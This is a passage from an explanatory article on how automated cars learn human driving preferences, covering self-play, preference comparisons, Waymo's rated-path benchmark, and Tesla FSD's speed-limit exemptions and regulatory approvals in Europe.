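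The study also shows why rewards can be hard to infer from behaviour. The researchers gave each simulated driver a random penalty between 0 and 1 for leaving the road. Drivers with very low penalties left the road more often, but above 0.25 the size of the penalty made no difference. An observer could not use how often cars left the road to tell a driver with a penalty of 0.3 from one with a penalty of 0.9.

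It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from self-play itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training one car among replayed and rule-following cars with training in which up to ten nearby cars used the same model. The two methods did about equally well on average.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

A reward for arriving safely does not fully specify how a car should drive. A car could earn it by driving in reverse, or on the left in a country that drives on the right, as long as everyone else did the same. Designers can add more terms to the reward, or they can penalise the model for departing too far from human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) takes the second approach, using a large imitation model.

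In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how little human driving data would be enough. Their reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a behaviour-cloning model on a small set of recordings. They then trained a new model by self-play, penalising it when its action probabilities differed from the cloned model's. The method resembles that of Lu and colleagues, but most of the training is simulated practice, equivalent to about 60 years of driving.

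They tested the models among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes.

| Training method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Drives that left the road | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |

Adding thirty minutes of recorded human driving to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds compared with self-play alone. The remaining collisions were also less severe, but the model left the road more often. With both versions, about 97% of cars reached their destination without colliding or leaving the road. The people in the tests couldn't react, so the results don't show how well either version would cooperate with real drivers.

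Cars trained with self-play alone took 38 steps on average to finish a scene, while those also trained with human data took 64. Discounting later rewards trains the model to hurry. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that people aim to arrive on time rather than as soon as possible, which resembles the satisficing in Siebinga's merging model. The cars trained with human data also left larger gaps and gave way more readily.

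This method requires less of the recordings than plain imitation or reward inference does. The engineer states the goal, and the recordings help the model choose among the ways of achieving it. The model doesn't have to copy every mistake in the recordings, and it drove much better than the cloned model that guided it. But the recordings can still influence trade-offs the reward doesn't settle, such as how long to wait for a gap, and the method doesn't separate drivers' preferences from their habits.

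### Whether an accurate copy behaves like a person

Researchers often judge a model by the distance between the path it predicts and the path the driver took. One such measure, root mean square error (RMSE), is the square root of the average squared distance. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) checked whether models with small errors also reproduce recognisable human behaviour. They gave three models three seconds of traffic from two American highways and had them predict the next five seconds.

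When a car joins the highway, whichever car is on course to reach the merging point clearly earlier usually goes first, and all three models reproduced this pattern almost perfectly. But one of them predicted each car's movement without using information about the others, so the pattern can emerge from the cars' speeds and positions alone. Reproducing it is not evidence that a model has learned how drivers respond to each other.

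The models had more trouble with courtesy lane changes, in which a driver already on the highway moves over to let someone in. On one highway, drivers changed lanes more often when they and a merging car were due to arrive within a second of each other, but none of the models showed a significant difference. The model with the smallest distance error predicted the fewest of these lane changes. All three also came within 30 centimetres of other vehicles more often than real drivers did, though such encounters made up less than 1% of the total.

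The evidence about courtesy is weaker than the evidence about merging order. The difference in human behaviour was statistically significant for only one of five time windows on one of two highways, and that result could be due to chance.

Srinivasan and colleagues also looked only at each model's most likely prediction. If drivers move over in 20% of such situations, a model that correctly gives moving over a 20% probability each time will never rank it first. Some of the courteous lane changes that seemed to be missing may have been among the predictions the researchers set aside. Their broader point still holds, because average distance gives little weight to a rare lane change that may matter a lot to another driver.

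### The realism score

The realism scores in the table above come from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which uses a measure that allows for more than one plausible future. Each entrant simulates a scene 32 times. The scoring software then makes histograms of nine features of the simulated driving, including speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object, and looks up how probable the recorded driving is according to each histogram. If the real car was travelling at 10 metres per second at some moment, and 40% of the simulated moments fall in the same speed band, that moment scores 0.4 for speed. The final score is a weighted average of the nine feature scores.

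Cornelisse tested this score in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, using scenes without recorded collisions or departures from the road. A model that acts at random scored 0.454, while the recording itself, repeated 32 times, scored only 0.820, which is the practical ceiling. A random driver therefore gets more than half of the highest achievable score, and a difference of a few hundredths between two models is larger than it looks.

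Collisions and leaving the road each make up a quarter of the score. The software records only whether a simulation included a collision and whether it included leaving the road. If Cornelisse adds one collision to each of the 32 copies of the recording, the score drops from 0.82 to 0.57. If one copy contains a collision at every moment and the other 31 contain none, the score hardly changes.

The histograms also combine all the moments of a drive, so they contain no information about timing. A car that brakes for a pedestrian and one that brakes just as hard three seconds later can get the same acceleration score.

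Errors in the data cause another problem. In 5,000 scenes of ordinary driving, 4.2% of the recorded paths appeared to include a collision and 16.3% appeared to leave the road. Cornelisse attributes nearly all of the collisions to labelling errors. When she removed these events from a copy of the recordings and compared it with the originals, the corrected driving scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the challenge's leaderboard.

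If the recorded crashes were real, a traffic simulation score should penalise a model that never crashes. The challenge's organisers designed the score to evaluate simulated traffic, and did not present it as a test of whether a car is fit for the road. But with these data, a model can gain points by reproducing mistakes in the labels. Cornelisse has a stake in the argument because her self-play method does worse than imitation on this score, but she has published the code for her calculations.

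She recommends treating collisions and leaving the road as a separate test that a model should pass, and measuring the model's timing and how it gives way or accepts gaps. Researchers could also ask people to rate the drives instead of measuring how far each one departs from a recording. Either approach would make it easier to distinguish a model that drives worse than the recorded person from one that only drives differently.

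## Asking people to compare and rate drives

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of drives because some driving, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, is hard to demonstrate, and because people struggle to say how much reward a manoeuvre should get. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), contrasts asking someone to rate a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10 with asking which of two manoeuvres is safer.

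But a comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a ten-second recording of a driver contains a hundred or so small decisions about steering and speed. If the drives are poorly chosen, the answer can provide no information at all, so much of the research concerns which drives to show.

### Choosing the next question

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, set out the method step by step. As in the taxi study, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the task is to find the weights. The computer starts by treating all weights up to a certain overall size as possible. It then shows two simulated drives that begin in the same situation, and updates its beliefs after each answer:

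P(weights | answer) ∝ P(answer | weights) × P(weights).

The noisily rational formula for two options gives the probability of each answer. Suppose the reward is speed minus k times closeness to other cars, and k could be 1, 2 or 4. Drive A scores 2 higher than drive B on speed and 1 higher on closeness. A is therefore better by 1 if k = 1, equally good if k = 2, and worse by 2 if k = 4. The person picks B.

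| Weight on closeness, k | Belief before | Probability of picking B | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 33% | 88% | 53% |

The answer makes a high weight on closeness more likely but does not rule out a low one, because the person may have made a mistake. Real weights can take any value, so the computer keeps a large random sample of plausible ones instead of listing them all.

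Sadigh and colleagues had the computer design each new pair of drives from scratch. They treated the plausible weights as a region of space. Each answer rules out part of that region, so they looked for the pair whose answer should rule out the most. If every answer halved the region, ten answers would leave about a thousandth of it. In driving simulations, this method found the true reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not design new drives for them.

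*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) points out that a computer can go wrong by choosing the question whose answer it is least able to predict. It may show two almost identical drives, where the answer is hard to predict only because the person has no reason to prefer either one. The paper proposes choosing the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the weights.

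Suppose only two sets of weights remain, and they are equally likely. If the drives are identical, the person has a 50% chance of picking A under both sets, so the answer provides no information. If the chance is 95% under one set and 5% under the other, the answer is just as hard to predict, but it will provide about 0.7 bits of information. The person will also find the question easy, because one drive is clearly better under either set of weights.

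Designing each pair this way took about 36 seconds in the driving simulation, a long wait for the person answering. Biyik and colleagues reduced this to about three seconds by picking ten pairs at a time from 500,000 ready-made ones. The ten pairs have to differ from each other because the computer picks them all before the person answers any of them. The ready-made drives don't need to be good, because people's choices between bad drives can also reveal the weights, as long as the drives cover a wide range of features.

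### What ten people's answers revealed

Biyik and colleagues then had ten people answer 150 questions each about simulated driving. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving in the simulated scene. Most people's weights were very similar, as in Sadigh and colleagues' earlier study, but two people differed from the rest in how they judged collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other mistook some collisions for near misses and thought them acceptable to keep up speed.

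A learner would infer from the second person's answers that they tolerate some collisions, when they gave those answers partly because they misread the clips. Asking people about drives avoids the errors they make at the wheel, but they also make errors when watching. If someone consistently mistakes collisions for near misses, asking more questions will not correct the error, just as recording more drives would not correct for a driver's short sight.

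### How people drive and how they want to be driven

If people drive the way they want a car to drive, they should like an automated car that copies them. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang et al., 2018) tested this with 15 students, most aged 18 to 24. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. They returned on a later date as passengers and watched an automated car handle four traffic situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own recorded driving, and another participant's.

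The researchers did not tell the students that one of the four driving styles was their own. They changed the scenery and the order of events, and smoothed the steering, because some people in a pilot study had recognised their own clumsy handling of the simulator. After each situation, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

The researchers gave each drive a defensiveness score, based on measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at a junction. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation.

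They nevertheless thought they were choosing their own style. In each situation, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, and the correlation between their preferred and believed styles was 0.86. But 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving, and the correlation between their believed and actual styles was only 0.40. One student, watching a recording of their own driving, said the car had left more room than they would have.

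The difference between the students' preferred style and their own driving was statistically significant in only two of the four situations when the researchers looked at each separately. In another, where a slow car forced a lane change, the average choice was slightly more aggressive than the students' own driving. The overall statistical test also counted each person's choices in the four situations as separate evidence, which makes the result look stronger than 15 people can support. Because the students had only four styles to choose from, the study shows the direction in which their preferences differed from their driving, but not the style they would ideally want.

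Even so, an engineer who learned from the students' driving would infer a lower weight on safety than one who learned from their ratings. There are at least three possible explanations, and each has a different implication for the car:

- A driver knows when he or she is about to brake, but a passenger does not, so the same gap feels more dangerous to the passenger. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. In that case the car should follow the ratings, at least while it is carrying passengers.
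- Drivers may value defensive driving but fall short of it through haste or habit. The ratings are again the better guide.
- The students had nowhere to be. Delay cost them nothing in the simulator, so their ratings may understate how much they care about time on a real trip.

Basu later studied the alternatives to demonstrations in a dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*. Researchers have also used demonstrations to make a first estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it. People then have fewer questions to answer, provided the demonstrations roughly reflect what they want. If the demonstrations are consistently too aggressive, as in Basu and colleagues' study, the comparisons first have to correct that error.

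A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), examined where in the lane people want an automated car to drive. Only some participants preferred a style like their own. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to the traffic. This supports Basu and colleagues' conclusion but does not directly replicate it, because lane position is a different aspect of driving from speed and following distance. The paper cites eight publications in support of the usual assumption that drivers want a car to drive as they do, and seven in which some people preferred more conservative driving. It also includes the caveat that people's preferences may change once automated cars are common.

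### Three paths for each rare event

These studies asked ordinary people about everyday driving. Waymo instead had trained raters judge situations that most drivers rarely meet, such as a flock of birds on the road or someone falling off a scooter. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset of 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long. In one sample of 6.4 million miles of driving, an automated search found 6,888 miles that met the criteria for rare events. Human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found, or roughly 0.03% of the sample.

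For each rated recording, a person first finds the moment when the event becomes visible and the car begins to respond. A model then generates up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds, and software narrows these down to about a dozen that differ from each other. The rater picks three of them, including at least one good one, and scores each by starting at 10 points and subtracting some for each kind of fault.

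| What the rater checks | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Safety, including near misses | 2 |
| Obeying traffic law | 2 |
| Reacting in time | 2 |
| Unnecessary, sudden or overcautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency, including hesitation and needless lane changes | 1 |

Raters can take off more points when a path combines several faults. The best path in each scene scored at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. Waymo released the ratings for 479 recordings and withheld those for another 1,505 to judge entries in a public contest.

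A model that enters the contest will rarely choose exactly the same path as one of the three, so Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the contest's web page, gives a formula for partial matches:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0).

Here d is the distance between the model's path and the rated one, divided by a tolerance. The software calculates d separately along the road and across it and uses the larger value. For a car that starts at 11 metres per second or more, the tolerance after five seconds is 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres across it. The software makes the same check after three seconds, with tighter tolerances. The tolerances are also tighter for slower cars.

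Suppose a path is rated 10. A model that ends up within 1.8 metres to the side of it gets the full 10 points. At 2.16 metres, d is 1.2 and the score is 6.3. At about 2.5 metres, the score is 4, assuming the model is off by the same proportion at three seconds.

Four is also the lowest possible score. A model gets a 4 if it copies a path rated 1, but also if it finds a sensible path unlike any of the three. The score can therefore show that a model did what a rater approved of, but not that it drove badly.

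### What the 82% refers to

The usual alternative is average displacement error, the mean distance between the model's path and the recorded one. Among 19 contest entries, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between displacement error and rater score. One entry had one of the smallest errors but a rater score well below most of the others. This comparison doesn't show which measure is better.

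The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports a more direct test. The researchers ran the rated paths in a traffic simulator, where the car followed each path exactly and other road users reacted to it. They recorded whether the car collided, left the road, went the wrong way, strayed from its route or failed to make progress. The rater score matched the simulator results on which path was best in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for displacement error.

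The test was about predicting which of a few given paths would turn out best in a simulator. It did not measure how well the score predicts real crashes, what passengers would prefer, or how well a model would do if it had to keep choosing what to do next. If the researchers compared all three rated paths in each scene, guessing would be right 33% of the time, so displacement error did only modestly better than chance.

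Several features of the test make 82% less impressive than it seems. Raters could look ahead in the recording and see what the other road users did next, so they were not predicting the outcome blind. The simulator results also overlap heavily with the raters' instructions, which mention collisions, traffic law and progress. The car followed paths that the raters had already scored, so the test mainly checks their ratings. It provides little evidence about the formula for partial matches, which every contest entry depends on.

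However, the raters may have been right in some of the remaining 18%. The simulator counted leaving the road as a fault, but according to the supplement, fixed rules wrongly penalise a car for doing so to avoid a collision.

### What the instructions decide in advance

Two raters who use the same list of deductions and see the same faults should give similar scores, even if one cares far more about efficiency. Waymo needs this consistency to run a fair contest. But Waymo, not the raters, decided how a traffic offence compares with needless braking. A reward function fitted to these ratings will therefore partly reflect Waymo's two-point and one-point deductions.

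The fixed deductions would make a strange reward function by themselves. A path that hits another car but is legal, prompt and efficient would lose 2 points and score 8, the same as a path that brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. In practice, a collision probably also involves a late reaction and a traffic offence, which would lower the score to 4, and raters can deduct more for the combination. The ratings are sensible because faults tend to occur together and raters use their judgement.

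Some evidence suggests that instructions produce agreement. Biyik and colleagues told their ten participants to aim for safe and efficient driving, and most ended up with nearly the same weights. The same people also compared simulated throws of a ball towards two baskets, and could choose which basket to aim for. In that task, their weights fell into four groups. People probably do agree more about driving than about baskets, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference. But similar answers from people given the same instructions are weak evidence that they would make the same trade-offs without those instructions.

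Disagreement between raters can also be useful. In the research on response times, agreement between people was a good guide to how strongly they preferred one option. If nine out of ten people would wait behind a cyclist, the case for waiting is probably clearer than if six would. Detailed instructions reduce noise in the ratings, but they also remove some of this information.

Raters also see the road differently from drivers. They can pause the recording, watch it again and see what the other cars did next, so a driver's lucky guess may look like good judgement. They do not feel the braking or the pressure of being late. The three paths they rate last only five seconds and begin once the danger is visible, so they cannot show whether a careful driver would have slowed down ten seconds earlier. After the crash in Santa Monica, Koopman made the same objection to Waymo's comparison with an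 attentive human.

### Taking over as an answer

A person supervising an automated car expresses a preference whenever they take over. Each takeover happens in a situation that the car itself got into, which solves one of the problems with ordinary recordings. The DAgger method also uses an expert's corrections, but it needs an answer for every situation the car reaches, whereas a supervisor acts only when something seems wrong.

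In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) tried to learn more from each takeover. Their driving simulator shows where the car will be over the next second if it continues with its current action. A supervisor who sees that the car is about to crash takes control with a gamepad. The researchers count the supervisor's action as better than the car's, and assume that it would also have been better at the next few positions on the predicted path.

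Suppose the car is heading for a parked lorry and the supervisor steers left. The computer labels steering left as better than going straight now, and also 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds later. The car can then learn what to do in positions that it never reached, because the person took over first. Training raises

log [1 / (1 + exp(−β(log π(human) − log π(car))))],

where π(human) and π(car) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two actions. This is the formula for paired comparisons, with log-probabilities in place of rewards. The model learns directly from the preferences, and no separate reward function is necessary. It also learns by ordinary behaviour cloning from what the person did after taking over.

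| Training method | Steps driven by a person | Drives that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| Best earlier method using takeovers | 4,900 | 46% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 2,900 | 76% |
| The person driving | – | 95% |

At ten steps a second, 2,900 steps is less than five minutes of human driving. The whole training run took 12 minutes. Extending each correction further into the future helped at first, because it covered more dangerous positions. Performance fell beyond about 0.4 seconds, because a car already beside the lorry needs to steer differently from how it should have steered a second earlier.

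Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately, though they acknowledge that real people do not. The timing of a takeover is also ambiguous, in much the same way as the decision to cross a junction. A late takeover may mean that the supervisor does not mind a small gap, trusts the car to brake, or was slow to notice. Showing the predicted path reduces the uncertainty about whether the supervisor expected the car to brake, but a supervisor in a real car usually has to guess what the car is about to do.

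Knox and colleagues raise a related objection to a common measure of progress in automated driving, the miles a car drives between takeovers. A nervous safety driver takes over often, which lowers this number. But some of those takeovers prevent crashes, so the miles between collisions may go up. The measure depends on the driver's caution as well as the car's ability. A reward function inferred from the same takeovers would also depend on both.

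### Preferences without people

After imitation training, recent driving models often go through a second stage that engineers call preference tuning. The term comes from work on language models, where people usually provide the preferences, but in driving the preferences may come from a formula.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, provide an example. Their model first proposes a set of paths for each scene. The researchers keep the quarter that are closest to what the recorded driver did and score each of these with

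R = ω₁ log(human-likeness) + ω₂ log(no collision) + ω₃ log(on the road) + ω₄ log((5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12).

Each quantity in brackets lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers set the weights ω. They label paths that score above −0.6 as desirable and those below −1.0 as undesirable. Training then makes the desirable paths more likely and the undesirable ones less likely. Because the method does not need pairs, it can use more of the paths than methods that compare a winner with a loser.

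Because the total uses logarithms, a path with a collision score near zero gets a very poor total, no matter how much progress it makes. This is an improvement on adding up points. But nobody compared any drives, and the only human evidence is the recorded path. The "preferences" are a hand-written reward function in another form, and any mistake in its weights or thresholds will appear in the car's driving.

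Engineers can also use Waymo's ratings for this stage, which does bring in human judgement. Xu and colleagues describe two contest entries that had similar designs and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Poutine, trained with the rater score as its reward, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, trained with displacement error, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difference in what reinforcement learning achieved to the choice of reward.

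That is plausible, although the two models also learned from different data. The larger problem is that Poutine's training and test used the same measure. A model could raise its score by driving better or by learning which kinds of paths raters tend to choose, and the contest result doesn't show which happened. Testing both models in a reactive simulator would be a fairer comparison.

### Testing a reward against a parked car

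Comparisons can also be used to test any reward function. If people agree that one drive is worse than another, the reward function should give it a lower total. Knox and colleagues apply this kind of test by comparing a parked car with a car that crashes halfway. Their comparison does not need a model of human error, because everybody gives the same answer. A single wrong ordering shows that the reward function is flawed, though a reward function that passes many such tests may still have flaws.

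A second test asks how much risk the reward function would accept. Write G for the total reward of a drive, and suppose that a car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(completed) − G(crash)).

With the earlier scores of 100 for a completed trip, 0 for a parked car and −200 for a crash, p is two thirds. The car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, which here is two. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash gives

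distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip,

or the same 25 kilometres as before if each trip is 10 kilometres long.

Of the nine published reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test, even the most cautious would favour letting a car drive if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. This may be partly because designers were thinking about how to train the car as well as what they wanted it to do. In 13 of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, the reward function included bonuses or penalties to encourage behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes may speed up learning, but it also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

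One defence of a low crash penalty is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it might learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The final reward function would then express what the designers want, and the lower penalties would only be a training aid.

A reward function can fail this test and still produce fairly safe driving. Cornelisse and colleagues' reward was 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. If a parked car scores 0, p is one half, so one crash for every completed trip scores as well as staying parked. Yet their cars caused collisions in only 0.7% of test drives. In most traffic a car can arrive without a collision, so it gains nothing by risking one. The size of the penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, such as when the car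 must decide whether to set off in thick fog.

Comparing clips is a poor way to find the right size for the crash penalty. If people always prefer a slow drive to a crash, their answers show that the crash penalty is larger than the penalty for delay, but not whether it should be ten times as large or 100,000 times. To find out, a researcher would have to ask about probabilities, such as what chance of a crash someone would accept to save a minute. The yellow-light study suggests that people's answers would be unreliable when the chance is small.

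Knox and colleagues looked for a rough answer in the law instead. American states let sober 16- and 17-year-olds drive but prohibit drunk driving, so the level of risk that society accepts probably lies between the crash rates of these teenagers and drunk drivers. That range is wide, and it reflects attitudes to human drivers, from whom people may tolerate more risk than from a machine. But driving laws also take account of pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents, which a passenger's rating of a comfortable ride does not.

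## Tesla in Europe: when ordinary driving exceeds the speed limit

Drivers often break the speed limit. An automated car among speeding drivers can obey the limit or match their speed. Tesla has asked European authorities to let its cars exceed the limit to keep up with traffic in some circumstances.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and motorways while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. FSD does not meet every requirement of UN Regulation 171, which covers this kind of driver assistance. The EU can exempt new technology from such requirements, but the manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026).

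### A speed to suit the traffic

Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence for the application, lists five requested exemptions. The fifth would let the car match the speed of surrounding traffic in certain cases, even above the speed limit it has detected.

In Europe, two Tesla functions can take the car over the speed limit. Contextual Max Speed automatically raises the car's maximum speed to suit the traffic, and Speed Offset lets the driver choose a percentage above the detected limit. Tesla originally allowed an offset of up to 50%, so a car that detected a limit of 50 km/h could drive at 75 km/h. According to Traficom, Tesla justified the offset by saying that the car sometimes misreads a limit and would otherwise drive too slowly, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers exceed it. Traficom accepted that the offset gives drivers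 flexibility but pointed out that it also lets them speed on purpose.

To support the exemption, Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test cars. In each, the contextual function had raised the maximum speed, the car was above the detected limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. Tesla then excluded samples with very slow traffic, which left 680. In 668 of these (98%), the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it.

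This is reasonable evidence that the function does not make the car the fastest on the road, but weak evidence about safety. A car following another in the same lane can hardly go faster than it for long, and the surrounding drivers may all have been speeding. Tesla concludes that the function corrects for wrongly detected limits. But Tesla did not select samples in which the detected limit was wrong, so in some samples the car may have been exceeding a correctly detected limit.

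The application also reports that in North America, Teslas using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, time of day, congestion or the difficulty of the situation, any of which may affect when drivers switch the system on. In Europe, its test cars covered about a million miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. However, trained drivers were ready to take over, and the result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three such collisions per million miles.

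### Approval, country by country

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes 18 months of assessment, including more than 1,000 test runs of its own and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. Reuters then reported that, according to independent researchers, Tesla had given the regulator misleading safety figures (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval. RDW replied that it had not relied on Tesla's data alone, and that nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no relevant incidents.

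Other member states could recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for an EU-wide vote. In June, Belgium became the fifth country to allow the system, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026).

Governments disagreed about the speeding. An Estonian official told reporters that it remained a concern, but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver is ultimately responsible (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla also defends the offset by pointing to the driver's responsibility, but InsideEVs reported that Sweden found this argument insufficient. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, asked the EU to reject both speed functions and argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the offset is unlawful.

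Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that on 3 November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum offset from 50% to 10%. The offset will also return to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions will be off by default. Germany had made its support conditional on the 10% cap and a new name, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

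EU-wide approval needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, which must also represent 65% of the EU's population. Italy's endorsement in November brought Tesla's total to 12, according to Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. The responsible committee could vote on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). After approval, the European Commission would have to propose changes to the general rules, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology.

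### Thirty zones and cycle streets in Belgium

In November 2026, several news outlets reported that Tesla's Full Self-Driving system had exceeded speed limits, tried to overtake cyclists illegally and displayed the wrong limits. They based their reports on a study by Johanna.be, a Belgian road safety organisation. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) had already covered the study in September. The researchers tested the system, with a supervising driver, in 30 km/h zones around Brussels and on six cycle streets, where the limit is also 30 km/h and cars may not overtake cyclists.

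*Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the 30 km/h zones. It displayed the wrong limit in 90% of them, sometimes moments after correctly reading a sign. It did not display the right limit on any of the six cycle streets, and the driver several times had to stop it from overtaking cyclists. Otherwise, it drove fairly courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way to them before it had to.

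Six streets are too few to estimate how often this happens across Belgium, but the system got all six wrong, which suggests a systematic fault. Before Belgium approved the system, officials ran a 5,000-kilometre test that, according to EVWire, was designed to include bicycle streets. Tesla also tested the system in six other European cities, where it passed in 99.5% of school zones. A test counted as a pass if the safety driver did not need to take over to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic offence. The result therefore depended partly on the driver's caution, as does the number of miles between takeovers.

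The average of 44 km/h has at least three possible explanations. The car may be using an incorrect limit of 50, which would put 44 below the limit. It may be using the correct limit of 30 with a 50% offset, which allows up to 45. Or it may be copying local drivers who do 44 themselves. The wrong limits on the display support the first explanation, at least for many of the zones.

Cutting the offset reduces how far a car may exceed the limit it has read, but doesn't prevent it from misreading the limit. With an offset of 10%, a car that has read a 30 km/h sign correctly may drive at 33 km/h, but one that has mistaken the limit for 50 may drive at 55.

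### Imitated or programmed?

Woodard's (2026) headline, *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, is a joke about how human these faults are. Tesla's system does learn from people, although behaving like a human driver is not evidence of that. Tesla describes the system's core as a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Trained operators drove about two million miles in Europe to collect examples, which Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data.

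These statements show that imitation is central to the system, but not how much other kinds of training contribute. They also show that Tesla selects some of the driving its network learns from. If the operators kept to the limit, their examples would teach the network to do the same, even if most drivers in the area speed.

None of this shows that imitation taught the car to speed, because Tesla presents the higher speeds as product features and drivers set the offset from the speed limit themselves. In the United States, drivers choose among five driving profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Electrek published a complaint from an owner who preferred the earlier version, which let him choose exactly how far above the limit to drive.

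An American recall is a clearer case of programmed rule-breaking. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because an earlier version of the system could roll through stop signs. According to Tesla's recall report to the road safety regulator NHTSA, the driver had to enable this function, and it worked only at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to be travelling below 5.6 mph and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Engineers had written these conditions, so the car was following a rule rather than reproducing behaviour learned from recordings. Tesla removed the function with a software update.

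If a network had learned from examples to roll through stop signs, engineers would have no single function to switch off. They would have to change its training or add a separate rule to override the habit. In Tesla's European city tests, the current system had a 92.9% pass rate at stop signs, the second-lowest among 24 types of situation. The pass rate does not show why the system failed the rest, so it is not evidence of a learned habit.

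### Formal and informal rules

Rolling through an empty junction is illegal but common, and researchers have studied how such habits can become informal rules. Björklund and Åberg (2005), in *Driver behaviour in intersections*, asked Swedish drivers about junctions where the law requires them to give way to traffic from the right. The drivers' answers depended on this formal rule, but also on road design and the other driver's behaviour.

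For example, a narrow lane may join a wide, busy road from the right. The driver in the lane has legal priority, but drivers on the wide road may expect to go first. This informal rule works if everyone knows it and the driver in the lane waits. An automated car that took its legal priority could cause a crash.

A car that learned the informal rule from recordings would fit in better where that rule holds, but it could cause trouble in a town where drivers follow the law. It would also need to recognise the occasional driver who follows the law where most people do not.

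Informal rules about speed differ from those at junctions, where who goes first often matters less than both drivers expecting the same thing. A driver who does 44 km/h past a school on an empty street is not coordinating with anyone. Keeping up with other cars is partly coordination, but it also affects people who have not agreed to it, such as someone waiting to cross.

### The case for keeping up and the case for the limit

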